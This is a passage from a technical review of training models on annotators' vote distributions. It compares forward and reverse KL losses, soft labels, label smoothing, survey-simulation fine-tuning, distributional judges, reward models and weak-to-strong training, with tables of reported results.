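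The researchers set the soft labels by hand according to how well the two datasets agreed, so again the labels were not vote shares. They gave the chosen relation a probability of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.6 and split the rest equally among the other four. The table shows F1 on one dataset's test set, averaged over five runs.

| Loss for the soft labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 38.60 |
| Cross-entropy | 38.36 |
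| Forward KL | 39.66 |
| Reverse KL | 39.65 |

Forward and reverse KL differ by 0.01 points, while forward KL and cross-entropy, which should train identically, differ by 1.30. The code treated the losses differently, which may explain this. The researchers applied a logarithmic normalization to the soft labels for forward KL but left it out for reverse KL because they found it did not work there. An experiment this sensitive to implementation details could not detect a modest effect of direction. It also measured only F1 on single labels, so it shares the main limitation of the 2021 study.

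### Soft labels against majority labels

The evidence for training on the full vote distribution is much stronger, but all of it comes from experiments with forward KL. Singh and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets. They tuned each method's settings separately and trained with ten random seeds. Two of the datasets were POPQUORN, which contains politeness ratings, and CIFAR-10H-Hard, a subset of CIFAR-10H chosen to cover many levels of disagreement.

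| Dataset | Classes | Labels per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 3 | 100 | 51.75% | 55.30% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 5 | 6.7 | 52.00% | 51.98% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H-Hard | 10 | 50 | 78.51% | 78.14% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Training on soft labels reduced KL on all three datasets, by about 20% on average, but improved accuracy only on ChaosNLI. Singh and colleagues give the average reduction in KL as 32%, which is the figure for the image dataset alone. The correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy also rose on every dataset, by 24% on POPQUORN and from 0.353 to 0.493 on the image dataset.

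The KL scores are not comparable across datasets, because the noise floor depends on the number of votes. The approximation (K − 1)/2n puts the floor at about 0.30 for POPQUORN and 0.01 for ChaosNLI. POPQUORN's score is higher (0.361 against 0.319), but the model's own error would account for only about 0.06 of it, compared with about 0.31 for ChaosNLI. Soft labels lower the raw POPQUORN score by only 16%, but after subtracting the floor, the model's own error falls by roughly half, from about 0.13 to 0.06. These figures are rough because the approximation can be far too high when votes are concentrated on a few classes.

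The large remaining error on ChaosNLI probably comes more from the model than from the loss. Singh and colleagues trained only a small classifier on fixed text features. Kohli fine-tuned a whole language model on the same dataset, also with forward KL on soft labels, and reached a KL of 0.136 on a different test split. Predicting one third for every label would give a KL of about 0.45. Using a fine-tuned model instead of fixed features seems to have reduced KL by more than soft labels did in either study.

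Similar results hold for expert annotators. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (Koller, Kauermann and Zhu, 2022) used satellite images that ten remote-sensing experts had sorted into climate zones. Training with forward KL on the experts' vote shares instead of majority labels improved classification performance and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

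### Label smoothing as a control

Soft labels could help simply because they make a model less confident. Label smoothing has that effect without extra annotation. For example, spreading 0.2 of the majority label's probability evenly across all three classes turns (1, 0, 0) into about (0.87, 0.07, 0.07) for every item, however much annotators disagreed.

Kohli tested five amounts of label smoothing on ChaosNLI, with five random seeds each. The table shows Kohli's result for a smoothing amount of 0.2, which gave the lowest KL. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh included label smoothing as a baseline on CIFAR-10H, where they trained an image classifier from scratch.

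| Training target | ChaosNLI, forward KL | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation | CIFAR-10H, forward KL | CIFAR-10H, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.487 | 0.575 | 0.290 |
| Smoothed majority label | 0.175 | 0.483 | 0.473 | 0.212 |
| Soft label | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.356 | 0.391 |

On ChaosNLI, smoothing achieved more than half the reduction in KL that soft labels did, but it did not help the model identify which items people disagreed about. No amount of smoothing raised the entropy correlation above 0.489, and on CIFAR-10H smoothing lowered it. Kohli found the same pattern with a second language model, where soft labels reached a correlation of 0.615 and smoothing reached at most 0.366.

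Temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained model's logits by the same constant, gave a similar result. It lowered the KL of Kohli's majority-label model from 0.226 to 0.212 but left the entropy correlation at 0.491. It also lowered the best smoothed model's KL to 0.161, which is still well above the soft-label model's.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran a more extreme check by shuffling the label distributions among images, which kept the total amount of disagreement the same but attached it to the wrong images. Accuracy fell to 12%, little better than guessing among ten classes. The benefit of soft labels therefore depends on matching each item with its own votes.

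Forward and reverse KL can produce different levels of confidence across a whole dataset, but a single temperature might remove much of that difference. A fair comparison would therefore adjust each model's temperature and report the entropy correlation, to show whether one model learned more than the other about individual items.

#### Smoothing the vote counts

Kohli also smoothed the soft labels themselves by adding a constant to each vote count before training with forward KL. The scores below are forward KL from the full hundred-vote distributions of other items.

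| Added to each count | 3 votes per item | 10 votes per item |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| 1/3 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.209 | 0.145 |

With three votes, adding one to each count hurt the score considerably, as expected, since the loss is unbiased without smoothing. With ten votes, light smoothing brought the score almost level with the 0.136 from a hundred votes, probably because the model had been fitting some of the noise in individual items, including labels that got no votes by chance. These runs used only one random seed for the model, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

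### Few or many labels per item

Forward KL evidently works well even with very few votes per item. When Kohli varied the number of votes, three per item reduced KL from 0.232 with majority labels to 0.154, and a hundred reduced it only to 0.135. In a smaller test on DICES-990, a collection of conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe, KL fell from 0.323 with majority labels to 0.082 with three votes and 0.054 with 58.

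A project with a fixed budget has to choose between labeling more items and collecting more labels per item. Zhang, Gong and Choi studied this choice in 2021 with a budget of 150,000 labels. Their baseline used one label per item. The alternative replaced 10,000 of those items with 1,000 items that had ten labels each, and used these 1,000 items for a final stage of training.

| Test set | Training data | Forward KL | Agreement with the hundred-vote majority |
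|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI part of ChaosNLI | One label per item | 0.547 | 68.8% |
| SNLI part of ChaosNLI | 1,000 items with ten labels | 0.219 | 73.2% |
| MNLI part of ChaosNLI | One label per item | 0.753 | 57.8% |
| MNLI part of ChaosNLI | 1,000 items with ten labels | 0.183 | 68.4% |

The extra labels may explain only part of this large improvement. The items with ten labels came from ChaosNLI, as did the test items, and so were unusually contentious, whereas the items with single labels came from ordinary SNLI and MNLI training data. The final stage may therefore have helped partly because its items were more contentious. Mixing the two kinds of data in one stage brought no improvement, which fits that explanation. A cleaner test would compare ten labels on each of 1,000 contentious items with one label on each of 10,000 equally contentious items.

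Some of the gain did not require new labels. Spreading a little probability evenly across the labels in the baseline's predictions lowered KL from 0.547 to 0.342 on SNLI and from 0.753 to 0.363 on MNLI, though it could not change which label the model ranked first.

With a budget of only 15,000 labels, training on items with ten labels still improved KL, but on SNLI the model spread its predictions too widely, with an average entropy of 0.985 compared with 0.563 for the human votes. KL was 0.22 whether the repeated labels were divided into five, ten or twenty per item, but the totals were 170,000, 150,000 and 140,000 labels respectively, so the budgets were only roughly equal.

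### Fourteen training methods

Kurniawan and colleagues made the broadest comparison of losses, testing 14 training methods on six datasets with six metrics, and using a smaller and a larger language model on most of the datasets. Soft labels and repeated labelling, the two standard forms of forward KL, did best overall. Both beat majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric, and at least one of them was among the top methods in about 90% of combinations. They usually equalled or beat even methods that trained directly on the scoring metric.

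None of the 14 methods used reverse KL or the Jeffreys divergence. The closest was Jensen–Shannon divergence, which performed well, but generally behind soft labels and repeated labelling. With m = ½(p + q) as the midpoint of the two distributions, the gradient of this divergence with respect to logit zⱼ is

½ qⱼ(log(qⱼ/mⱼ) − KL(q‖m))

The gradient of Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same factor qⱼ as the reverse KL gradient, so a model that gives a label almost no probability is slow to raise it. If annotators split (0.6, 0.4) and the model gives the minority label a probability of 0.001, the gradient for that label is about −0.003, compared with −0.40 for forward KL. Jensen–Shannon divergence also favors the majority label when items have few votes. Either property could explain why it performed worse. But unlike reverse KL, it stays finite when a label has no votes, so its result is only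 indirect evidence about reverse KL.

Two other methods use losses that do reward seeking or covering modes. Both compute a separate cross-entropy loss for each of an item's votes. One trains only on the smallest of these losses, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on any one label that someone chose. The other trains only on the largest, which is lowest when the model divides its probability equally among the labels that anyone chose. For a 60/30/10 split, complete confidence in any of the three labels minimizes the first loss, and giving each label a probability of one third minimizes the second.

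Both methods ranked near the bottom. The first ranked last, and on ChaosNLI and the Arabic dataset ArMIS it did consistently worse than majority labels. A third method, which used each distinct label once, ranked between them. All three ignore how many people chose each label. Forward and reverse KL both retain that information when the target is p, so neither is as extreme as the names "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" suggest.

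Repeated labelling beat soft labels with the larger model, LLaMA, on ChaosNLI and on a hate-speech dataset. On ChaosNLI the two losses have the same average, so the advantage there must come from how training proceeds. Training longer on soft labels did not close the gap. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model benefits from seeing one vote at a time, but they did not tune the learning rate for LLaMA, and a different rate might have suited soft labels better. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's results with individual votes were in the same direction in all 12 comparisons, though none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

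### The missing comparison

A limited literature search found no study that trained classifiers with both KL directions on the same annotators' votes and then scored the predicted distributions. Similar studies leave out reverse KL. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) compared soft-label cross-entropy, Jensen–Shannon divergence and squared error as losses for detecting hate speech. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) used forward KL as its main measure of how well models matched human labels.

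The comparison would take little compute on ChaosNLI, since researchers could repeat Kohli's short fine-tuning runs using reverse KL with several smoothing constants. If the mathematics carries over to real models, forward and reverse KL should give similar results with a hundred votes per item, except on labels that almost nobody chose, but with three votes their results should differ more as the smoothing constant gets smaller.

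## Language models fitted to survey answers and human ratings

Researchers also fine-tune large language models to predict how people will answer survey questions, rate summaries or choose between chatbot replies. Most use forward KL, which brings the models much closer to the human distributions, even on new questions. Only one study, on simulating surveys, gives reverse KL as its loss. Its model scores almost the same as a forward-KL baseline, but the code may have computed forward KL too, so the result is weak evidence about which direction works better.

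### Reading a distribution from answer tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. To get a distribution over answers, researchers label the options with letters such as A, B and C, end the prompt where the answer should begin, and read the logits of those letters. A softmax over these logits alone gives the predictive distribution q. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 in the full vocabulary, q is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). This softmax leaves out the other half of the probability, which belongs to tokens that are not valid answers.

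Training can use either set of probabilities. If S is the total probability of the valid answers, the full-vocabulary probability of answer i is S qᵢ, and the cross-entropy is

−Σ p log(S q) = −Σ p log q − log S

The first term is the usual forward loss on the renormalized distribution. The second only trains the model to give one of the listed answers. Reverse KL doesn't split this way, because the human distribution gives zero probability to every token that is not an answer, which makes reverse KL over the full vocabulary infinite. Researchers therefore have to renormalize before using it.

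### Why models tuned to give one answer start out overconfident

After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers usually tune it to give good responses. One method trains it on a single example response per prompt. This is hard-label training, and its loss is lowest when the model assigns all the probability to that response.

Reinforcement learning can concentrate the probability further. It rewards preferred responses and usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Skobelev and colleagues note that the ideal result multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward higher by 3β, its odds rise by a factor of about 20 and the split becomes 95 to 5. This process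 does not fit the split to the share of people who would give each answer.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with human answers on OpinionQA, a set of about 500 questions from Pew Research Center polls. Before fine-tuning on surveys, the base version of Llama-2-7B had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.173 from the human answers, slightly better than the 0.178 from giving every answer equal probability. The chat version's distance was 0.308 because it put a high probability on one answer letter, such as A.

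Skobelev and colleagues compared how often two independent answers agree when they come from people and when they come from a model. For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), two people agree 46% of the time. Two answers drawn from the overconfident prediction (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) agree 68% of the time, about 1.5 times as often. On three large surveys, the median ratio of model agreement to human agreement was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the four tuned models. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human rate of agreement, so tuning does not always cause overconfidence.

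Some of these models can describe a distribution correctly but do not sample from it accurately. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to simulate a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. In five common families of distributions, it could correctly state the family and parameters for at least 90% of the targets, but its samples were far from the target distributions.

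If a model is overconfident before fine-tuning, that is a practical reason to prefer forward KL, because reverse KL is slow to raise a probability that is close to zero. When Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model with forward KL, its distance from the human answers on OpinionQA fell from 0.308 to 0.109, close to the fine-tuned base model's 0.106. On questions from a different survey, the chat model's distance was still larger, at 0.148 compared with 0.121 for the base model.

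### Forward KL on poll answers by subgroup

Suh and colleagues trained on 3,229 Pew questions that are not in OpinionQA. They used 22 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as region, income, religion or party. Each prompt contains a group and a question, and the target is the weighted share of that group's respondents who chose each answer. They chose forward KL because it penalizes a model for underestimating common answers. They trained only small matrices added to the model, a method called low-rank adaptation.

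The models were tested on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which another organization runs. The table gives average Wasserstein distances.

| Model | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | GSS, before | GSS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
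| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

The distance fell by 32–40% on OpinionQA and 39–42% on the GSS. Suh and colleagues give the first range as 32–46%, but their table does not support this. They estimated how much distance sampling alone would cause by redrawing the respondents at random and comparing the result with the original answers. This sampling distance averaged about 0.03 on both tests, so most of the remaining distance comes from the models. The number of respondents varies widely between groups, and so does the sampling distance, which on OpinionQA ranges from 0.012 for white respondents to 0.089 for Muslims.

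The gains extended to groups outside the training data. For Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning closed an average of 47% of the gap between the original model and the sampling noise for the 22 training groups, and 43% for 23 others. The model had also learned to use the group named in the prompt. It trained on only two levels of education, but its predictions for six levels differed in roughly the way people's answers do, which the base model's did not.

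Training on a quarter of the data produced 72–78% of the improvement. Extrapolating the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral-7B to about 0.07, which is still more than twice the sampling noise.

#### Different targets, same direction

Suh and colleagues also compared several ways of presenting the human answers to Llama-2-7B. In one, they used only the most common answer. In another, they made 50 or 100 copies of each question and assigned answers to the copies in proportion to the votes.

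| Training target | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Full vote shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on the most common answer barely improved on the original model's 0.173. The other three targets gave similar results, as expected, because the copies amount to repeated labelling with rounded vote shares. Suh and colleagues argue that full vote shares have a larger advantage than rounding can explain, but the difference with 100 copies is only 0.001 to 0.002, which could easily be variation between training runs. All four rows use forward KL, so the comparison again favors the full distribution but doesn't test the direction of the KL divergence.

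They tested one other loss, the Wasserstein distance itself. On held-out questions, training with it gave about the same Wasserstein distance as training with forward KL, but a higher KL. Forward KL can rise sharply when a model gives a rare answer almost no probability, while the Wasserstein distance hardly changes. They kept forward KL because Wasserstein training gave no better result and needs ordered answers.

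### A study that gives reverse KL as its loss

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) considers a researcher who has a small survey and wants to know what a larger one would have found for each subgroup. The paper defines a subgroup by its answers to five or six background questions on traits such as age, gender and political views.

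Their method has two stages. The first fits the model to each subgroup's observed answers, and Huang and colleagues write that it takes the same approach as Suh and colleagues. However, the formula they print is

Σ q log(q/p̂)

This is reverse KL, while Suh and colleagues used forward KL. Huang and colleagues also ran Suh and colleagues' token-level method as a baseline, which gives an indirect comparison. The table shows Wasserstein distances for Qwen3-4B.

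| Test | Token-level baseline | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, European Social Survey | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.107 |
| New questions, World Values Survey | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.055 |

Either the baseline used forward KL and the first stage used reverse KL, in which case direction made almost no difference, or both used the same loss. The paper includes no code, so this can't be checked directly, but the printed formula would not work on much of the data. One question has an 11-point scale, so a subgroup with ten or fewer respondents must leave at least one point without a vote, which makes reverse KL infinite. Huang and colleagues describe no smoothing that would prevent this.

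Replacing zeros with a tiny number would keep reverse KL finite but should have changed the results. If 5% of a subgroup would give an answer, there is a 60% chance that none of ten people from that subgroup will choose it. With the zero replaced by one in a million, reverse KL would then push the model's probability for that answer close to zero. This is hard to reconcile with a difference of 0.001 in the final distance.

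It seems more likely that the printed formula doesn't match the code. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a KL function that takes the model's log-probabilities first and the target second, but computes KL(target‖model). Answers with no votes contribute zero. Anyone who trained with this function and wrote the formula in the order of its inputs would have reported reverse KL while training on forward KL.

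The match on new questions is weaker evidence for this explanation. The targets there are national answer distributions, each from well over a thousand people, so few answers have no votes. Forward and reverse KL could give similar results on such data even if the losses differed.

#### Comparing the model with its own training sample

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a fine-tuned model predicts a subgroup's answers better than the small survey it was trained on. For each of five datasets, they drew 1,000 to 4,000 respondents for training and treated the full dataset as the truth. The simplest prediction, which needs no model, is the subgroup's vote shares in the training sample.

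| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample, no model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Token-level baseline | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Both stages | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

The token-level baseline reproduces the sample's noisy vote shares, so it improved on them only slightly. With Llama3-8B, it was worse than the sample. Depending on the dataset, the baseline was closer to the truth than the sample in 48–63% of subgroups.

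This test somewhat disadvantages the models because the full dataset includes the training sample. In the two Chinese surveys, the sample makes up about 40% of the data used as ground truth. The comparison is still valuable, and most studies of survey simulation omit it.

#### Pooling the differences between subgroups

The second stage relies on the idea that a change in one background trait shifts opinion similarly across many groups. For example, the difference between rural and urban respondents may be similar for younger and older people. Huang and colleagues estimate each shift by comparing the scores at matching percentiles of two groups' distributions, combining all pairs of groups that differ only in that trait. They then apply the shift to one group's predicted distribution to create a target for another. They update only the smaller group's prediction, since its votes are less reliable.

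Adding this stage reduced the distance from 0.118 to 0.107 on the same questions and from 0.073 to 0.055 on new ones. In 94–99% of subgroups, the predictions were closer to the truth than the sample was. Huang and colleagues estimate that reaching the same accuracy without the method would take two to three times as many respondents.

The theorem supports the general idea more than the exact procedure. It assumes that each trait multiplies the odds of an answer by the same factor in every group. For example, if living in a city triples the odds of being satisfied among young people, it must also triple them among older people. But the training procedure moves scores along the scale instead of multiplying odds, and the two operations generally give different distributions. The experimental results are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

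The printed loss for the second stage is also reverse KL, and it is again unclear whether the code used that direction. Whichever direction it used, pooling evidence across groups clearly reduced the error. The printed change of direction in the first stage had no visible effect.

### Judge models trained on vote shares

Developers often use language models as judges to rate other models' output. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (conference title *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained judges to predict the distribution of human verdicts. They used four datasets: SNLI and MNLI, with five labels per sentence pair; SummEval, in which people rate summaries from 1 to 5; and MT-Bench, in which people choose between two chatbot replies or call a tie.

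A model can predict the majority label more often than another model and still fit the distribution of human labels worse. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B matched the MNLI majority label 83.5% of the time but had a forward KL of 1.77. LLaMA3.1-8B matched it only 70.5% of the time, with a lower forward KL of 0.67.

#### The majority-label term

The loss of Chen and colleagues combines forward KL from the vote shares, with a weight of 0.8, and cross-entropy from the majority label, with a weight of 0.2. They describe the second term as a way to stabilize training, but it also changes the target. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the combined loss is the same, up to a constant, as forward KL from

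0.8 p̂ + 0.2 r

where r is the majority label. A vote of three to two becomes 68 to 32 instead of 60 to 40.

This introduces a bias that more items cannot remove. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between many items, each with five votes, on which 30% of people hold the minority view. That view wins the majority of votes on 16% of the items, so the model learns 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.16, or 0.27, instead of 0.30.

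#### Worst-case perturbation

To keep the model from memorizing the noise in a few votes, Chen and colleagues change the vote shares p̂ during training. For each item, they look for the distribution p′ within a Euclidean distance of 0.25 from p̂ that has the highest forward KL to the model's current prediction. They approximate this worst case with five small steps and then train the model on the result.

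With two labels, this limit allows each share to move by about 0.18. If an item's votes are unanimous, the worst-case distribution is also unanimous as long as the model gives the other label a probability above about 7%. Below that, the worst case gives the other label an 18% share, and the loss pushes the model's probability for it back up. The perturbation therefore acts like label smoothing that begins only when the model becomes very confident.

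Worst-case perturbation also shifts the average target slightly towards minority views, because dissenting votes have room to move further from the majority while unanimous ones do not. In the example with a 30% minority, exact worst-case perturbation alone would make the model predict 0.32. Adding the majority-label term lowers this to 0.29. The two departures from plain forward KL largely cancel here, which may help explain why Chen and colleagues got their best results with both.

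The table shows forward KL on test items.

| Dataset | Model | Majority labels | Combined loss | Combined loss with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Qwen2.5 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| MNLI | LLaMA3.1 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| SummEval | Qwen2.5 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| SummEval | LLaMA3.1 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| MT-Bench | Qwen2.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

On MNLI, most of the improvement came from using the vote shares, and perturbation added little. A second table in the paper gives 0.27 and 0.24 for what appear to be the same two Qwen2.5 models, so the uncertainty in the MNLI results is about as large as the effect of perturbation.

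Part of the remaining 0.23 is sampling noise, and how much depends on how much people disagree on the test items. With five labels per item, even a perfect model would score about 0.05 when 98% of people agree and 0.23 when they split 60/30/10.

Perturbation also added little on SNLI, but it mattered more on SummEval and MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench comparison is guaranteed only one human verdict, and with one verdict the vote shares are the same as a majority label, which probably explains why the combined loss brought no improvement there. Perturbation helped by keeping the model from becoming too confident in single votes. Ordinary label smoothing might have achieved much of the same gain, but Chen and colleagues did not test it. They also describe no separate validation set, so they may have used the test items to choose the perturbation size and the majority label's weight, which would inflate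 the full method's results.

### Individual answers and unfamiliar topics

Skobelev and colleagues trained on one respondent's answer at a time with cross-entropy, which minimizes forward KL on average. They used the GSS, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, and evaluated each combination of question and demographic group with at least 60 respondents. After about 3,000 training examples, all twelve pairs of model and survey had a median agreement ratio within 10% of the human level.

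Fine-tuning on smaller amounts of data could make the results worse. Qwen3.5-2B started with a ratio of 0.99 on the GSS, but early fine-tuning raised it to 2.22 before more data brought it back to 0.99. A few individual answers give little information about a distribution, and a model can become overconfident by fitting them too closely.

With all the training data, the median forward KL fell to between 0.01 and 0.05, from a range of 0.29 to 8.24. Sampling noise alone contributes about 0.025 for a question with four answers and 60 respondents, so the best models were close to the limit of what the data can measure. However, the scores are somewhat too low because they include training respondents.

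Skobelev and colleagues prove that the chance that two of the model's answers match differs from the chance that two people's answers match by at most √KL(p‖q), so a model that fits well enough must also have the right diversity. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, so the same bound holds with √KL(q‖p), and the result does not favor forward KL.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B, with cross-entropy on vote shares, which is again forward KL. On held-out Pew poll questions, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing one temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17, so about half the gain required only a general reduction in confidence, and the rest required learning how people answer particular kinds of question.

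Jo then trained on one topic at a time. Training on any topic improved predictions on every other topic, with one exception. The largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions.

#### Answers longer than one token

Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people give short answers in their own words. An answer such as "umbrella" may consist of two tokens, "um" and "brella". Its probability is then the probability of "um" times the probability of "brella" given "um". Jo arranged the answers to each question in a tree and trained the model to match the human distribution at every branch.

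Forward KL for complete answers would weight each branch by the share of people whose answers pass through it. Jo's loss gives all branches at the same depth equal weight, so a branch with two people counts as much as one with fifty. A model that matched every branch would minimize both losses, but one that cannot would devote more of its capacity to rare answers under Jo's loss.

Training modestly reduced the average total variation distance on held-out questions, from about 0.74 to 0.67. The share of these questions for which the model produced none of the answers that people gave fell from 30% to 20%. A model is much more likely to miss an answer altogether when it has to produce the options itself.

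#### Side effects

Fitting a model to human distributions can change its other behavior. After Jo trained a model on poll questions, it did worse on most subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on MMLU but often cut stories short and told jokes without a punchline. The second result probably comes from training on very short answers rather than from the loss.

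Arabi and colleagues also found that cross-entropy on target distributions harmed a model's general abilities. Their alternative rewards the model for sampling outcomes that are too rare in its own output, which on average reduces the squared error Σ (q − p)². For the coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, training lowered the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%. The method largely preserved the model's other abilities. But the model learns only from outcomes it samples, so, as with reverse KL, training rarely raises the probability of an answer that starts with almost none.

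### Reward models and repeated ratings

A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train a language model. Most reward models give each response a single number, which hides any disagreement between raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one that produces a distribution of scores instead. The model learns to predict random noise added to a human score, with squared error as the loss. To predict a score, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Repeating this gives a sample of possible scores.

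Like forward KL, this loss averages over the human scores rather than the model's own predictions, but it is neither forward nor reverse KL.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on responses that several people had rated from 0 to 4. In 43% of cases, helpfulness ratings of the same response differed by at least two points. The simplest baseline predicts the same overall distribution of ratings for every response. Lower scores in the table are better.

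| Rating | Prediction | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Reward model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Same distribution for all | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Reward model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Same distribution for all | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The reward model was better on all three measures for helpfulness but only on the Wasserstein distance for correctness. This distance takes the order of the ratings into account, so the model seems to have learned roughly how high the ratings for a response would be, but not their exact spread.

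The model was also more likely to predict separate clusters of scores when people disagreed. It did so for 63% of responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings were at most one point apart. The mismatch may arise partly because Wang and colleagues draw samples using guidance, a technique that exaggerates the influence of the particular response on the prediction. The scores therefore do not come from the distribution the model learned, and samples drawn without guidance might match the human ratings more closely.

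## Evidence from comparisons with other kinds of target

Many more experiments compare forward and reverse KL using another model's predictions as the target than using human votes. Most study distillation from a teacher model to a student. They are only indirect evidence about annotators, because a teacher's softmax gives every label some probability, which keeps reverse KL finite without smoothing. With three or five human votes, the most harmful problem for reverse KL is that it becomes infinite when a label gets no votes and the target isn't smoothed.

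The targets also contain different kinds of error. Chance variation in vote shares averages out over many items, but a teacher's systematic mistakes don't average out when more items of the same kind are added. Most of these studies also measure accuracy or the quality of generated text, and few measure how closely the student's distribution matches its target.

### Weak-to-strong training

The strongest evidence for reverse KL comes from weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's predictions. Researchers use this setup to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

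A good teacher model's small probabilities carry information. Given a photograph of a cat, the teacher may assign more probability to "tiger" than to "dog" because cats look more like tigers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that a weak teacher's small probabilities are often wrong, and that forward KL makes the strong student copy these errors while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the labels the teacher is confident about. A student that can match its target exactly would copy the errors under either loss, so the argument holds only if the student has limited capacity or is trained briefly.

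#### The theorem

Let t be the true distribution, w the weak model's prediction and s the strong model's prediction after training on reverse KL. Averaged over inputs, Yao and colleagues prove that

KL(t‖s) ≤ KL(t‖w) − KL(s‖w)

If the weak model's error is 0.20 and the two models differ by 0.05, the strong model's error is at most 0.15. If the strong model can copy the weak one exactly, the difference is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

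The theorem assumes that the strong model can represent the truth, and that its possible predictions form a convex set, so that the average of any two is also possible. A second theorem relaxes the first assumption and adds error terms, but still requires convexity. Yao and colleagues write that the convexity assumption holds when only a model's last linear layer is trained. That is true of the layer's raw scores but generally not of the probabilities that a softmax computes from them. For example, a two-label classifier with one input feature can have weights that make its predicted probability for one label rise from almost 0 to almost 1 as the feature increases, or weights that keep it at 0.5. The average of these two predictions rises from about 0.25 to about 0.75, which no choice of weights can produce.

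For a softmax layer on fixed features, forward KL has a matching guarantee. Its gradient is zero at the optimum, so the errors s − w average to zero when multiplied by any feature. If the layer can represent the truth, log(s/t) is a linear function of the features plus a term that is the same for every label. Together these facts give

KL(s‖t) = KL(w‖t) − KL(w‖s)

Error here means KL from the model to the truth, the opposite order from the one used in the theorem for reverse KL. The theory therefore gives no clear reason to prefer reverse KL when training a last layer.

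#### The experiments

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on choosing the preferred of two chatbot replies. They trained a weak model on 4,000 correctly labelled examples and used it to predict labels for 4,000 others. They then trained a strong model on those predictions for one epoch. With GPT-2, they ran each of 12 combinations of weak model, strong model and dataset three times, and reverse KL gave higher average accuracy than forward KL in all 12. The Pythia results were similar.

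The 12 wins out of 12 are unlikely to be due to chance, even though the combinations share models and data. But the task has only two labels, so it cannot test whether reverse KL ignores unreliable differences among several unlikely labels, as in the tiger and dog example.

Another possible explanation is the size of the gradients. Suppose the strong model starts at an even split. If the weak model gives one reply a probability of 0.60, the gradient is about 0.10 under both losses. If it gives 0.99, the gradient is 0.49 under forward KL and 1.15 under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore gives more weight to the examples on which the weak model is confident. If the weak model is right more often on those examples, this would raise accuracy after one epoch.

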